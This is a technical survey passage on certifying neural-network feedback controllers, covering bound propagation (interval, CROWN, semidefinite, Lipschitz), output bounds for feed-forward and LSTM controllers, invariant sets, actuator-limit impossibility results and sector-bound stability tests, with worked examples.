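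Interval bounds can widen from layer to layer, which numerical analysts call the *wrapping effect*, a term from the study of dynamical systems. A rotated square needs a larger upright box to contain it, and when that box is rotated, it needs a larger one still. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially even when every layer is a rotation or another map that preserves distances.

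Multiplying matrices before taking absolute values avoids some of the loss of precision. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of the network, where they merge the last linear layer with the linear property they want to check. Non-linear activations prevent this in the other layers, unless something linear replaces the activations.

### Linear relaxation and CROWN

A *linear relaxation* replaces the activation function by one straight line above it and one below it, valid on the neuron's interval. Let a ReLU's pre-activation z range over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The best upper line joins the two end points of the graph, and any line through the origin with slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line:

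αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line and the lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1 enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

For tanh, the choice of bounding lines depends on which way the curve bends. On positive intervals it bends downwards, so the chord between the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On negative intervals the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve to the right of zero, and the lower line is built the same way from the right end point. If the point of contact would fall outside the interval, the chord is used instead. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) set out these rules in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General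 Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced the CROWN method.

In the running example, suppose x is between 1 and 2. The next state, 1.1x − tanh(x), is then between 0.338 and 1.236. Interval arithmetic bounds 1.1x and tanh(x) separately and gives the wider range [0.136, 1.438]. Linear bounds replace tanh(x) with a line. For the upper bound on the next state, we use the chord 0.762 + 0.202(x − 1), which lies below tanh on this range. The resulting bound is linear in x and reaches its maximum at x = 2, where it gives the exact value, 1.236. For the lower bound, we need a line above tanh, such as a tangent. The tangent at the midpoint, x = 1.5, gives 0.285, while the tangent at x = 1 gives the exact value, 0.338.

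CROWN applies the same idea to a whole network by working backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it goes through the following steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations.
2. Replace each activation that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Substitute zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and repeat from step 2 until only the input x remains.

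The result is the inequality output ≤ λᵀx + d. Over a box with centre c and radii r, its right-hand side is at most λᵀc + |λ|ᵀr + d. Absolute values appear only in this last step, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel first. Swapping the two lines gives a lower bound in the same way.

In the first example, neither interval contains negative numbers, so the upper and lower lines of each ReLU are both z. Substituting backwards gives (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, so the range shrinks from [−1, 3] to the single value 1. For the eight rotations, the substitutions multiply the matrices into the identity before taking any absolute values, so the bounds of 19 and 21 are again exact.

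Drawing the lines requires an interval for each neuron's pre-activation value. Li and colleagues explain that the tightest option is to run the same backward procedure for every hidden neuron, starting from the first layer. For m layers of n neurons each, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations. The CROWN paper still reports bounds for networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and tanh networks took only about 20 per cent longer than ReLU ones. These networks were image classifiers, and the bounds were used to check whether small changes to a picture could alter its label.

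### Optimised slopes

The lower slope α can be chosen freely, but a bad choice can lose much of the gain. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but does not always give the tightest bound on the output.

The tent function from earlier, T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½), makes this visible. On [0, 1] it stays between 0 and 1, but intervals give [−2, 2]. For an upper bound, the second ReLU has a negative coefficient and needs its lower line, so

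T(x) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − ½) = 2α + (2 − 4α)x.

The maximum of the right-hand side over [0, 1] is the larger of 2α and 2 − 2α. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give 2, no better than the interval bound, while α = ½ gives the exact answer, 1.

α-CROWN starts from the rule of thumb, then adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the search can stop at any time. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that adjusting the slopes matters because the slack from poorly chosen ones compounds through the later layers. Each gradient step requires one full backward pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes.

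Smooth functions allow more choice of bounding lines, because the points where the lines touch the function can move too. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) presents a method for optimising these lines. The method verified more test cases than α-CROWN, even for GELU, for which α-CROWN has specially designed lines. On networks that classify handwritten digits, it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN for all but one of the activation functions.

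### Splitting neurons and inputs

Some looseness remains however well one chooses the slopes. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1] and consider

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

whose true maximum is 2. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the upper lines are ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2). Their sum is x₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3. No slope can improve this. At x = (1, 0), setting both neurons to 1.5 satisfies every constraint of the two triangles, so any method that relies on the triangles alone must allow for a total of 3.

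In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that such relaxations can give for a range of image classifiers. Even these bounds left open most of the gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the upper limit that attacks established.

The barrier applies only to the triangle relaxation, though. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by bounding each ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ hold throughout the square, and adding them bounds the sum of the two ReLUs by 2, its exact maximum.

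The more common remedy is to split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, which removes its relaxation error. Splitting both neurons in the example gives four cases, with outputs 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0, none of which exceeds 2. Splitting only the first neuron doesn't help here, because the bound is still 3 when that neuron is active. To limit the number of cases, verifiers use heuristics to choose which neurons to split and which branches to discard, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes.

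Each case adds a constraint, such as z ≥ 0 for an active neuron, which the bound should use. Solving a linear program for every case would do this, but slowly. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) instead includes the constraint in the backward pass. If z ≥ 0, adding βz with β ≥ 0 to the expression being bounded cannot lower it, so an upper bound on the new expression also holds for the original. The method then tunes β together with the slopes. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this lets a graphics processor bound thousands of cases in parallel.

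A tanh neuron has no kink at which to split its input range, and after a split the function is still curved on each part, though less so. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table, which the verifier reads as it runs.

The alternative is to split the box of inputs into smaller boxes and bound the network on each one. Narrower inputs give narrower pre-activation intervals throughout the network. Halving an interval reduces the gap between tanh and its chord to about a quarter, and as the intervals shrink, more of them lie entirely on one side of the ReLU's kink. With n inputs, halving every side of the box once produces 2ⁿ pieces, which is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. A controller's input is usually a state with only a few components, so input splitting is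 often the better choice there, and Li and colleagues use it for their control problems.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Linear bounds treat each neuron separately, whereas a *semidefinite relaxation* also includes products between neurons. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains the construction, which starts from the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 given earlier for y = ReLU(z). Let v be a vector containing the number 1, the inputs and all the activations, and let M = vvᵀ be the matrix of their pairwise products. The three conditions are linear in the entries of M, so the difficult constraint is M = vvᵀ itself. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that M be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem convex.

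For the pair of ReLUs above, the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, between the triangle bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2. The relaxation reaches 2.41 with a matrix that no real input could produce. ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) are never negative, so their product can't be either, but the matrix entry that stands for it is about −0.21.

The *doubly non-negative relaxation* rules out such matrices. It writes each pre-activation as a positive part minus a negative part, and requires every entry of the matrix of products to be non-negative as well. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the standard semidefinite relaxation and the exact answer on small random two-input networks, 100 for each architecture. The standard bounds became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the doubly non-negative bound was exact in all but two instances.

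The semidefinite program is slow to solve for large networks. Its matrix has a row for every neuron, so the number of entries grows with the square of the network's size, and the time standard solvers take grows with the cube. In a scaling test, the direct solver ran out of memory on a network with only 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues replace the large matrix by YYᵀ, where Y has just two columns, and the solution time then grows far more slowly. But the smaller problem is not convex, so its solution may be only a local optimum, in which case its value is not a valid bound. They therefore search for a certificate that the solution is global. The search succeeded in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the architecture, but it is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original, so for now proving a bound still requires a slow computation. The tested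 networks were also untrained, and the paper leaves open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained ones.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite reasoning only to improve the lines. CROWN computes its lines for boxes, even when the inputs come from a ball. For a layer of n ReLUs with inputs in a ball centred at zero, the improved lines are tighter by a factor of up to √n. The method could suit stability proofs well, because the sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, and a linear change of coordinates turns an ellipsoid into a ball.

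### Lipschitz bounds

A *Lipschitz constant* of the controller is a number L such that

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y. It bounds how much the output can change instead of where each neuron lies. If the state is within a distance r of the equilibrium, the control input is within Lr of its equilibrium value.

The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. When the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms is a valid L. For the eight rotations, this product is 1. The corners of the input square are √2 from its centre, so each output is within √2 of 20, which is much tighter than the interval radius of 16. For the network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), the two norms are √2 each, so L = 2. The output at x = 0 is 1, so on [−1, 1] the output lies in [−1, 3], the same range that intervals gave.

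LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds a smaller L by semidefinite programming. It turns the limits on the activation's slope into quadratic constraints and looks for the smallest L that they allow (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). The original version allowed a more general matrix of multipliers, but there are counterexamples to it, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one non-negative multiplier per neuron. For the two-neuron network, LipSDP gives L = 1 and the range [0, 2].

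That constant is the best possible over all real x, since the output has slope 1 between −2 and −1. On [−1, 1], however, the output is constant, so a *local* Lipschitz constant would be 0. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The matrix in LipSDP also grows with the number of layers. Their algorithms instead solve one small problem per layer, so computation grows only linearly with depth, and they use each neuron's slope range on the given input region. When the region is small enough, the result approaches the size of the network's actual derivative. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adopts an earlier, global version of this approach for feedback loops and reports that its fastest variant needs almost the same time and memory regardless of depth.

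Computing a local Lipschitz constant still requires pre-activation intervals, because the slope ranges come from those intervals. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out that bound propagation gives little information about a large region, so a global constant may be more useful there.

### Depth, width, region size and training

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates how width and depth loosen interval bounds in networks with random weights and no activation functions. With one hidden layer of d neurons, the ratio of the true output range to the computed one falls in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 500 the ratio is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Each further layer multiplies the error, so the ratio falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling all the weights does not improve the ratio, because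 it changes both ranges by the same factor.

A larger input region can also loosen the bounds. In a purely linear network, doubling the region doubles both ranges and leaves their ratio unchanged. With activations, a larger region widens the gap between each curve and the lines that bound it. This widens the next layer's intervals, which makes that layer's lines looser too. The problem is greater for controllers than for classifiers tested against tiny changes to one picture, because designers want a controller's certified region to be as large as possible.

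Training can counteract much of this looseness. Gowal and colleagues added a term to the training objective for the worst outcome that the intervals allow, and gradually enlarged the input region from zero. In the trained networks, the intervals were nearly tight. For handwritten digits in which each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, intervals alone gave an upper bound of 8.21 per cent on the error rate, while a slow mixed-integer solver gave 8.05 per cent. The gap was larger on the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255, where the bounds were 55.88 and 49.98 per cent. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) penalised wide intervals in the hidden layers directly and matched or beat these results in fewer training steps.

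The constraint worsens the network's performance. Gowal and colleagues trained a network this way on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs, and it misclassified 84 per cent of unaltered test images, compared with 49 per cent for a normally trained network.

One can also build the limit into the network. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) use layers that guarantee a chosen Lipschitz constant, for example by dividing each weight matrix by its norm. They use that constant to derive bounds on the network's second and third derivatives, which speed up the verification. They accept that such networks can represent fewer functions. This matters little for V, since a Lyapunov function multiplied by a small positive number is still a Lyapunov function.

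A controller cannot be scaled down as freely, because that weakens the feedback. If the running example used u = −w tanh(x) with a weight w below 1, the bounds on u would shrink in proportion to w, but the region of attraction would shrink roughly in proportion too. It ends near ±10 for w = 1 and near ±5 for w = 0.5. Once w is 0.1 or less, the feedback no longer offsets the plant's 10 per cent growth at any state other than zero, so there is no region of attraction to verify.

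## When can the controller's output be guaranteed to stay bounded?

The interval, linear and Lipschitz bounds all start from a limited range of states. Some other bounds on the controller's output hold for every state because they follow from the network's architecture. These bounds matter in practice because a motor or valve has a limited output. If the controller's output exceeds that limit, the real closed loop behaves differently from the one in the proof.

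### Feed-forward networks

Suppose every neuron in the last hidden layer has an output between −1 and 1, as with tanh or sine. Let W and b be the weights and biases of the output layer. Then

|uᵢ| ≤ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| + |bᵢ|

for any input whatever, because the weighted sum cannot be larger than when every neuron sits at 1 or −1 with the most unfavourable sign. Earlier layers can use any activation function, since only the range of the last hidden layer enters the inequality. The weights do have to stay fixed, and a network that keeps learning needs a separate bound on them. In the running example the inequality gives |u| ≤ 1.

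This bound can be loose when the neurons' outputs partly cancel. For u = 3 tanh(x) − 3 tanh(x − 1), the bound is 6, but the output never exceeds 2.78.

An explicit clamp gives whatever limits the designer chooses, for any network and any state. Yang and colleagues apply one as the last step of their controller, after the correction that makes the target an equilibrium, so

u_lo ≤ u ≤ u_up

holds at every state for the chosen limits u_lo and u_up. The clamp is one more non-linearity in the loop, though, and a proof that leaves it out can be badly wrong. If the running example used u = −x, the loop would be x(k+1) = 0.1 x(k) and would converge from everywhere. With the same controller clamped to ±1, a state above 1 moves to 1.1x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x < 10.

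A network whose last hidden layer is ReLU usually has no limit on its output unless its input has one. If the states lie in a known box, interval propagation bounds the output directly. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality gives

‖u‖ ≤ ‖π(x) − π(0)‖ + ‖π(0)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ + ‖π(0)‖,

so the output is at most LR + ‖π(0)‖ as long as ‖x‖ ≤ R. Some ReLU networks are bounded everywhere, and the clamp itself is a combination of two ReLUs and a constant. But they are bounded because large terms cancel, which the sizes of the weights alone do not reveal.

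### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network has a memory, called its hidden state, which it updates at each step and uses to compute its next output. Such a controller suits plants whose sensors measure only part of the state, because past measurements help estimate the rest. However, its output can grow even if the measurements do not. For example, a controller might update its memory by ξ(k+1) = aξ(k) + tanh(y(k)) and output u = −ξ, where y is the measurement. With a = 0.9, the memory eventually stays within about ±10. With a = 1, a constant nonzero measurement makes the memory grow in magnitude forever, even though tanh always stays between −1 and 1.

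The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, avoids this problem for its output but still needs a condition on its memory. It keeps a cell state c and a hidden output h:

c(k+1) = g_f ⊙ c(k) + g_i ⊙ tanh(W_c y(k) + U_c h(k) + b_c),

h(k+1) = g_o ⊙ tanh(c(k+1)).

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors component by component. The forget, input and output gates g_f, g_i and g_o are sigmoid layers, so their values lie between 0 and 1. As *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) points out, each component of h is a product of two numbers of magnitude at most 1, so it stays within ±1. A linear output layer on top of h therefore has the same weight-sum bound as a tanh network.

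The cell state has no such fixed limit. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019) gives a condition under which the whole LSTM is input-to-state stable:

ḡ_f + ḡ_o ḡ_i ‖U_c‖ < 1,

where the bars denote upper bounds on the gates. The reason is short. Since |tanh(z)| ≤ |z|, the hidden output satisfies ‖h‖ ≤ ḡ_o‖c‖ after the first step, and therefore

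‖c(k+1)‖ ≤ (ḡ_f + ḡ_o ḡ_i‖U_c‖) ‖c(k)‖ + ḡ_i(‖W_c‖ ‖y(k)‖ + ‖b_c‖).

If the factor in front of ‖c(k)‖ is below 1, the effect of the old cell state fades, leaving only that of the inputs and the bias. When the forget gate is bounded by 0.8 and the other two gates by 0.7, this requires ‖U_c‖ < 0.41. An engineer can check this condition after training or enforce it during training. The paper also gives a stricter condition, under which two copies of the network that start with different memories but receive the same inputs eventually behave alike.

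Other papers modify this condition. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) shows that it is enough for each layer of a multilayer LSTM to satisfy its own condition. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) measures the state by its largest component and obtains a test that uses fewer of the network's parameters, but restricts the initial hidden state. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the condition by evaluating it only on an invariant set for the LSTM's own state.

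Fading can still be slow. Suppose the forget gate stays at 0.99, the input gate is close to 1, and U_c is zero, so the condition holds. A long run of positive errors can drive c to nearly 100. When the errors change sign, c needs about 69 steps to return to zero, and until then the controller pushes the wrong way. If the plant's deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step, it will be about 700 times larger after those 69 steps, even without that push.

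These conditions also concern the network alone, and a stable network can sit in an unstable loop. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, instead put the plant state x and the hidden state ξ into one vector and seek a quadratic Lyapunov function of both. For a linear plant, their matrix condition guarantees

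‖x(k)‖ ≤ √cond(P) ρᵏ ‖x(0)‖

from every initial plant state, if the hidden state starts at zero. P is the matrix of the Lyapunov function, cond(P) is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, and ρ is the rate of decay. The hidden state decays too, so the output stays bounded along every trajectory. The bound is proportional to the initial deviation, however, so a large enough deviation can call for more than any given actuator can deliver. The controller can produce such outputs because it includes a direct linear path from the measurement to the input.

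### The circularity between state and network bounds

Most of these bounds assume that the network's input is bounded. ReLU networks need a bounded state, and the LSTM's gate bounds need bounded measurements. But a bounded state is part of what the stability proof should show, so the proof seems circular. It uses the bound on the controller's output to show that the state stays in the region, but we know that bound holds only because the state is in the region.

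If the last hidden layer is tanh, the controller's output can be bounded without first bounding the state, because the weight-sum bound holds for any state. If the plant is also linear and stable by itself, this bounded input keeps its state bounded. For x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) with |u| ≤ 1, every trajectory enters or converges to the interval from −10 to 10. This interval can be the starting point for computing bounds on the hidden neurons.

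For an unstable plant, the way out is induction over time on a forward-invariant set. Yin and colleagues do this with an ellipsoid S, a sublevel set of a quadratic V, which they require to lie where their assumed pre-activation intervals hold. The argument for one step is as follows:

1. The state x(k) is in S, so every pre-activation at step k lies in its interval, and the bounds on the network are valid at that step.
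2. With those bounds the decrease condition gives V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)), so x(k+1) is in S as well.

If x(0) is in S, the argument applies by induction to every later step. The bounds at step k depend only on the state at step k, which the previous step has already placed in S, so the argument is not circular. A matrix inequality ensures that the ellipsoid fits inside the assumed intervals.

In the running example we can do the induction by hand. The function 1.1x − tanh(x) increases with x, so it maps [−3, 3] to [−2.305, 2.305]. A state that starts within ±3 therefore stays there, and |u| never exceeds tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. The induction fails at the first step for [−12, 12], because the image is [−12.2, 12.2], which extends beyond the original interval. Loose bounds can also leave a valid invariant set unproved. For example, interval arithmetic bounds the image of [−3, 3] by [−4.295, 4.295], which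 is too wide to show that the state stays within ±3.

Yin and colleagues apply the argument to an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.7 newton-metres. They assume that the angle stays within 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees, and that each first-layer pre-activation stays within ±0.1. The second assumption bounds the torque that the network can command, and therefore how much of that torque the limit can cut off. They then compute an ellipsoid that lies inside both assumed ranges, so both assumptions hold for every trajectory that starts in it.

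Widening the assumed intervals leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the bounds on the activations. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest certified region.

If the state is only assumed to stay in a set, the output bound can fail. Suppose the controller is u = 0.05 ReLU(−x) − 0.05 ReLU(x), which equals −0.05x, and the state is assumed to satisfy |x| ≤ 1. The network bound |u| ≤ 0.05 follows correctly from this assumption. But the closed loop is x(k+1) = 1.05 x(k), so a state starting at 0.5 leaves the assumed range at step 15. From then on the output exceeds its bound, and both the state and the output grow without limit. Calculating the network's bounds would not have revealed the error.

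According to Yang and colleagues, several earlier published methods also had this gap. They verified the decrease condition throughout a box and then certified the largest sublevel set inside it, but they didn't guarantee that this set was invariant, because a step could still leave the box.

### Finding invariant sets for a given controller

The induction requires finding a suitable set. Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together makes this easier, because the controller can change until such a set exists. A regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor cannot do this. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses this case.

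Invariance alone can be proved without a Lyapunov function. A set is invariant if the closed loop maps every state in the set back into it. When the set is a box, this is a condition on the inputs and outputs of one large network, and the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds described earlier with splitting, may be able to prove it.

But a stable loop may have no invariant box of a useful shape. Consider a loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth. It sends the corner (1, 1) of the square [−1, 1]² to a point 1.27 from the centre along one axis, outside the square, although every disc around the centre is invariant. Song and colleagues therefore change the coordinates. They train an *invertible* network T, one whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, so that a fixed cube C becomes invariant in the new coordinates. If g is the closed loop,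 the verifier checks that

T(g(T⁻¹(z))) is in C for every z in C.

When this holds, the curved set T⁻¹(C) is invariant in the original coordinates. Training penalises trajectories that leave a slightly smaller cube within three steps, with extra weight on starting points that have caused problems before. Only the final check counts as proof, so poor training can make the method fail but not certify a wrong set.

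Song and colleagues tested the method on 45 controllers and found an invariant set for every one: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart that balances a pole, and 5 for an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. They also ran the training method of Yang and colleagues with the controller held fixed, and it found no invariant sets. This comparison is weak evidence against the older method, which was designed to adjust the controller as well.

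The sets vary greatly in size relative to the preferred box that domain experts had specified for each plant. The typical pendulum set had 73 per cent of the preferred area, and the cart-pole sets had from 4 to 150 per cent of the preferred volume. The aircraft sets, with six state components, had about 0.02 per cent of the preferred volume, although in five of those components they spanned, at the median, more than half of the preferred range. The aircraft sets fill only about 0.3 per cent of the smallest box around them, so they must be thin or strongly curved. Whether a given state is inside therefore can't be determined from separate limits on each component, but it can be checked by applying T to the state and seeing whether the result is in the cube.

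Once the set is known, interval or linear methods can bound the controller's output without further assumptions. Song and colleagues propose using this bound to limit how far the real plant can drift between two sampling instants, but they tested only the discrete-time models. Their sets guarantee that the state stays inside, but not that it converges.

### Bounded output is not stability

A loop can be unstable at its target even when its state and the controller's output are both bounded. For example, suppose the stable plant x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) is controlled by u = −tanh(5x). The output stays between −1 and 1, and the state stays bounded. But the slope of the loop at zero is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so small deviations grow, and the state ends up alternating between about 0.52 and −0.52.

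With an unstable plant the consequences are worse. In the running example |u| cannot exceed 1, so from any state x ≥ 10 the next state is at least

1.1x − 1 ≥ x.

When the state is exactly 10, the full input can just hold it in place. Above 10, the excess grows by at least 10 per cent at every step. The tanh controller's region of attraction ends at 9.99999996, so even the best possible controller, with more neurons or better training, could extend it by only 4 × 10⁻⁸.

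The same argument works for any linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with limited actuators if A has an eigenvalue λ with |λ| > 1. Let q be a left eigenvector, meaning that qᵀA = λqᵀ, and follow the single number z = qᵀx. Multiplying the plant's equation by qᵀ gives

z(k+1) = λ z(k) + qᵀB u(k).

Let β be the largest value of |qᵀBu| that the actuators allow. Then |z(k+1)| ≥ |λ| |z(k)| − β, and if

|z(k)| ≥ β/(|λ| − 1),

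the right-hand side is at least |z(k)|. From such a state |z| can never decrease, so the state can never reach zero or approach it. If λ is complex, the same inequalities hold with |z| as the modulus of a complex number. In continuous time the threshold is β divided by the real part of λ.

The derivation holds however the controller chooses u, so the limit applies to networks of every size, with or without memory. Every certified region must lie between the two thresholds, in the band |qᵀx| < β/(|λ| − 1) when λ is real. Doubling the actuator's strength doubles the width of the band, and a plant that grows by 20 per cent per step instead of 10 has a band half as wide. In the printed version of his 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) lists among the basic facts about unstable plants that "closed-loop systems with unstable components are only locally stable". He complains that control engineers do not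 always take these facts to heart, and his examples of dangerous unstable plants include the Saab Gripen, a prototype of which crashed on landing in 1989.

Local stability remains possible, because small deviations require only small inputs. *Parametrization of completeness in symbolic abstraction of bounded input linear systems* (2014) states that a continuous-time system can be stabilised locally if some linear feedback gives the closed loop only eigenvalues with negative real parts.

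Bounded inputs can also stabilise a plant globally if the plant does not grow exponentially. In continuous time, no eigenvalue may have a positive real part, and some linear feedback must be able to stabilise the plant. *Global stabilization of classes of linear control systems* (2015) describes these conditions as necessary and sufficient, and for two classes of such plants it also limits how fast the input may change, as real actuators do. Sussmann, Sontag and Yang (1994), in *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*, gave two constructions for the general case, one of which is a neural network with one hidden layer. Yang, Sontag and Sussmann (1997) proved a counterpart for discrete time, where every eigenvalue must have magnitude at most 1.

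If we change the growth factor in the running example from 1.1 to 1, the loop becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − tanh(x(k)) and converges to zero from every state. A state of 100 falls by only about 1 per step, however, so no single exponential rate holds for all starting states. The form of the controller also matters. Clamped linear feedback cannot globally stabilize a chain of three or more integrators, in which each state component is the rate of change of the one before it, but more elaborate bounded controllers can.

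The impossibility result applies to linear plants and does not always hold for non-linear ones. Near its upright position, a pendulum behaves like an exponentially unstable linear system, and a linear model predicts a point beyond which the motor cannot bring it back. But gravity's torque never exceeds mgl, the product of the pendulum's weight and length, and a weak motor can sometimes swing the pendulum up in several passes. Yang and colleagues certify a region of attraction for a pendulum whose motor can supply only a third of mgl, which is enough to hold it still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Such plants can therefore sometimes recover from beyond the point the linear model predicts, and the size of the certified region depends on how closely the proof follows the non-linear model.

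## How do sector bounds make the stability test solvable?

When a neuron's pre-activation has a known range, its activation function lies between two straight lines over that range. A *sector bound* expresses this as a quadratic inequality. If the plant is linear and V is quadratic, the condition that V decreases is also quadratic. The two inequalities can then be combined into a *linear matrix inequality*, a convex condition on an unknown matrix that standard solvers can decide efficiently.

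A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αz and βz, or in one formula,

(φ(z) − αz)(βz − φ(z)) ≥ 0.

Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1] for every z. A *local* sector bound holds only on an interval and can be much narrower. For z between −z̄ and z̄, tanh lies in the sector [tanh(z̄)/z̄, 1], whose lower line passes through the end points of the graph on that interval. The sector is [0.76, 1] for z̄ = 1 and [0.33, 1] for z̄ = 3.

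### The Lur'e problem and Aizerman's conjecture

Sectors are much older than neural controllers. In 1944 Anatoly Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov studied a linear system with one non-linear element in its feedback loop. The *Lur'e problem* is to determine whether such a loop is stable for every function in a given sector. If it is, stability can be established without knowing the element's exact curve, only that it lies in the sector.

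Even if the loop is stable when the element is replaced by any constant gain κ in the sector, it may be unstable with the element itself. Mark Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that this could not happen, but the loop with a single ReLU described earlier is a discrete-time counterexample. Its plant is z(k+1) = −0.3 z(k) − 0.9 z(k−1) + u(k) and its controller is u = −1.3 ReLU(z). If we replace 1.3 ReLU(z) by κz, both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.95 for every κ from 0 to 1.3, so the loop converges, but with the ReLU it diverges. The eigenvalue test fails here because it assumes a constant gain, and a function in a sector acts like a gain φ(z)/z that changes with z, and therefore from one step to the next.

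The *circle criterion*, a valid test from the 1960s, compares the plant's Nyquist plot with a circle whose diameter runs along the real axis from −1/α to −1/β. The Nyquist plot is the curve in the complex plane that shows the plant's response to sinusoidal inputs of every frequency. If the plant is stable by itself and the plot neither enters nor encircles the circle, the loop is globally asymptotically stable for every function in the sector. When α = 0, the circle becomes the half-plane to the left of −1/β.

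For the plant in the ReLU example, the leftmost point of the plot is at about −5.11, so the criterion proves stability for the sector [0, 0.195]. Constant gains are stable up to 1.6. The criterion's limit is much smaller because it covers every function in the sector, including functions that change over time.

For one non-linear element, and under mild conditions, the circle criterion holds exactly when some quadratic V decreases for every function in the sector. A network has dozens of non-linear elements, too many for the criterion's single plot, but the search for V extends to any number of them.

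### From the network to a matrix inequality

Yin and colleagues carry out this search for a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). They first separate the activation functions from everything linear. If we measure the state, the input and the value of every neuron from their equilibrium values, the biases drop out, and a network with two hidden layers becomes

z₁ = W₁x, z₂ = W₂a₁, u = W₃a₂.

All three equations are linear. The only non-linear relation left is the one between each neuron's pre-activation and its own activation.

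The next step replaces that relation with a sector centred on the neuron's equilibrium value. Suppose a tanh neuron's pre-activation is 0.5 at the equilibrium and ranges from −1 to 2. The chord from the equilibrium point to the right end of the graph has slope 0.335, and the chord to the left end has slope 0.816. The smaller slope is the lower limit of the sector. The upper limit can be 1, the steepest slope of tanh, or a tighter 0.943, the slope of the steepest chord from the equilibrium point.

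Now number the neurons of all layers j = 1, …, n, and give each a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0. The test looks for a positive definite P and multipliers such that V(x) = xᵀPx satisfies

V(Ax + Bu) − V(x) + Σⱼ λⱼ(aⱼ − αⱼzⱼ)(βⱼzⱼ − aⱼ) < 0

for every x and every vector a, unless both are zero. The vector a is free, so it need not be something the network would produce. For the values that the network does produce, every term in the sum is at least zero, so V must fall.

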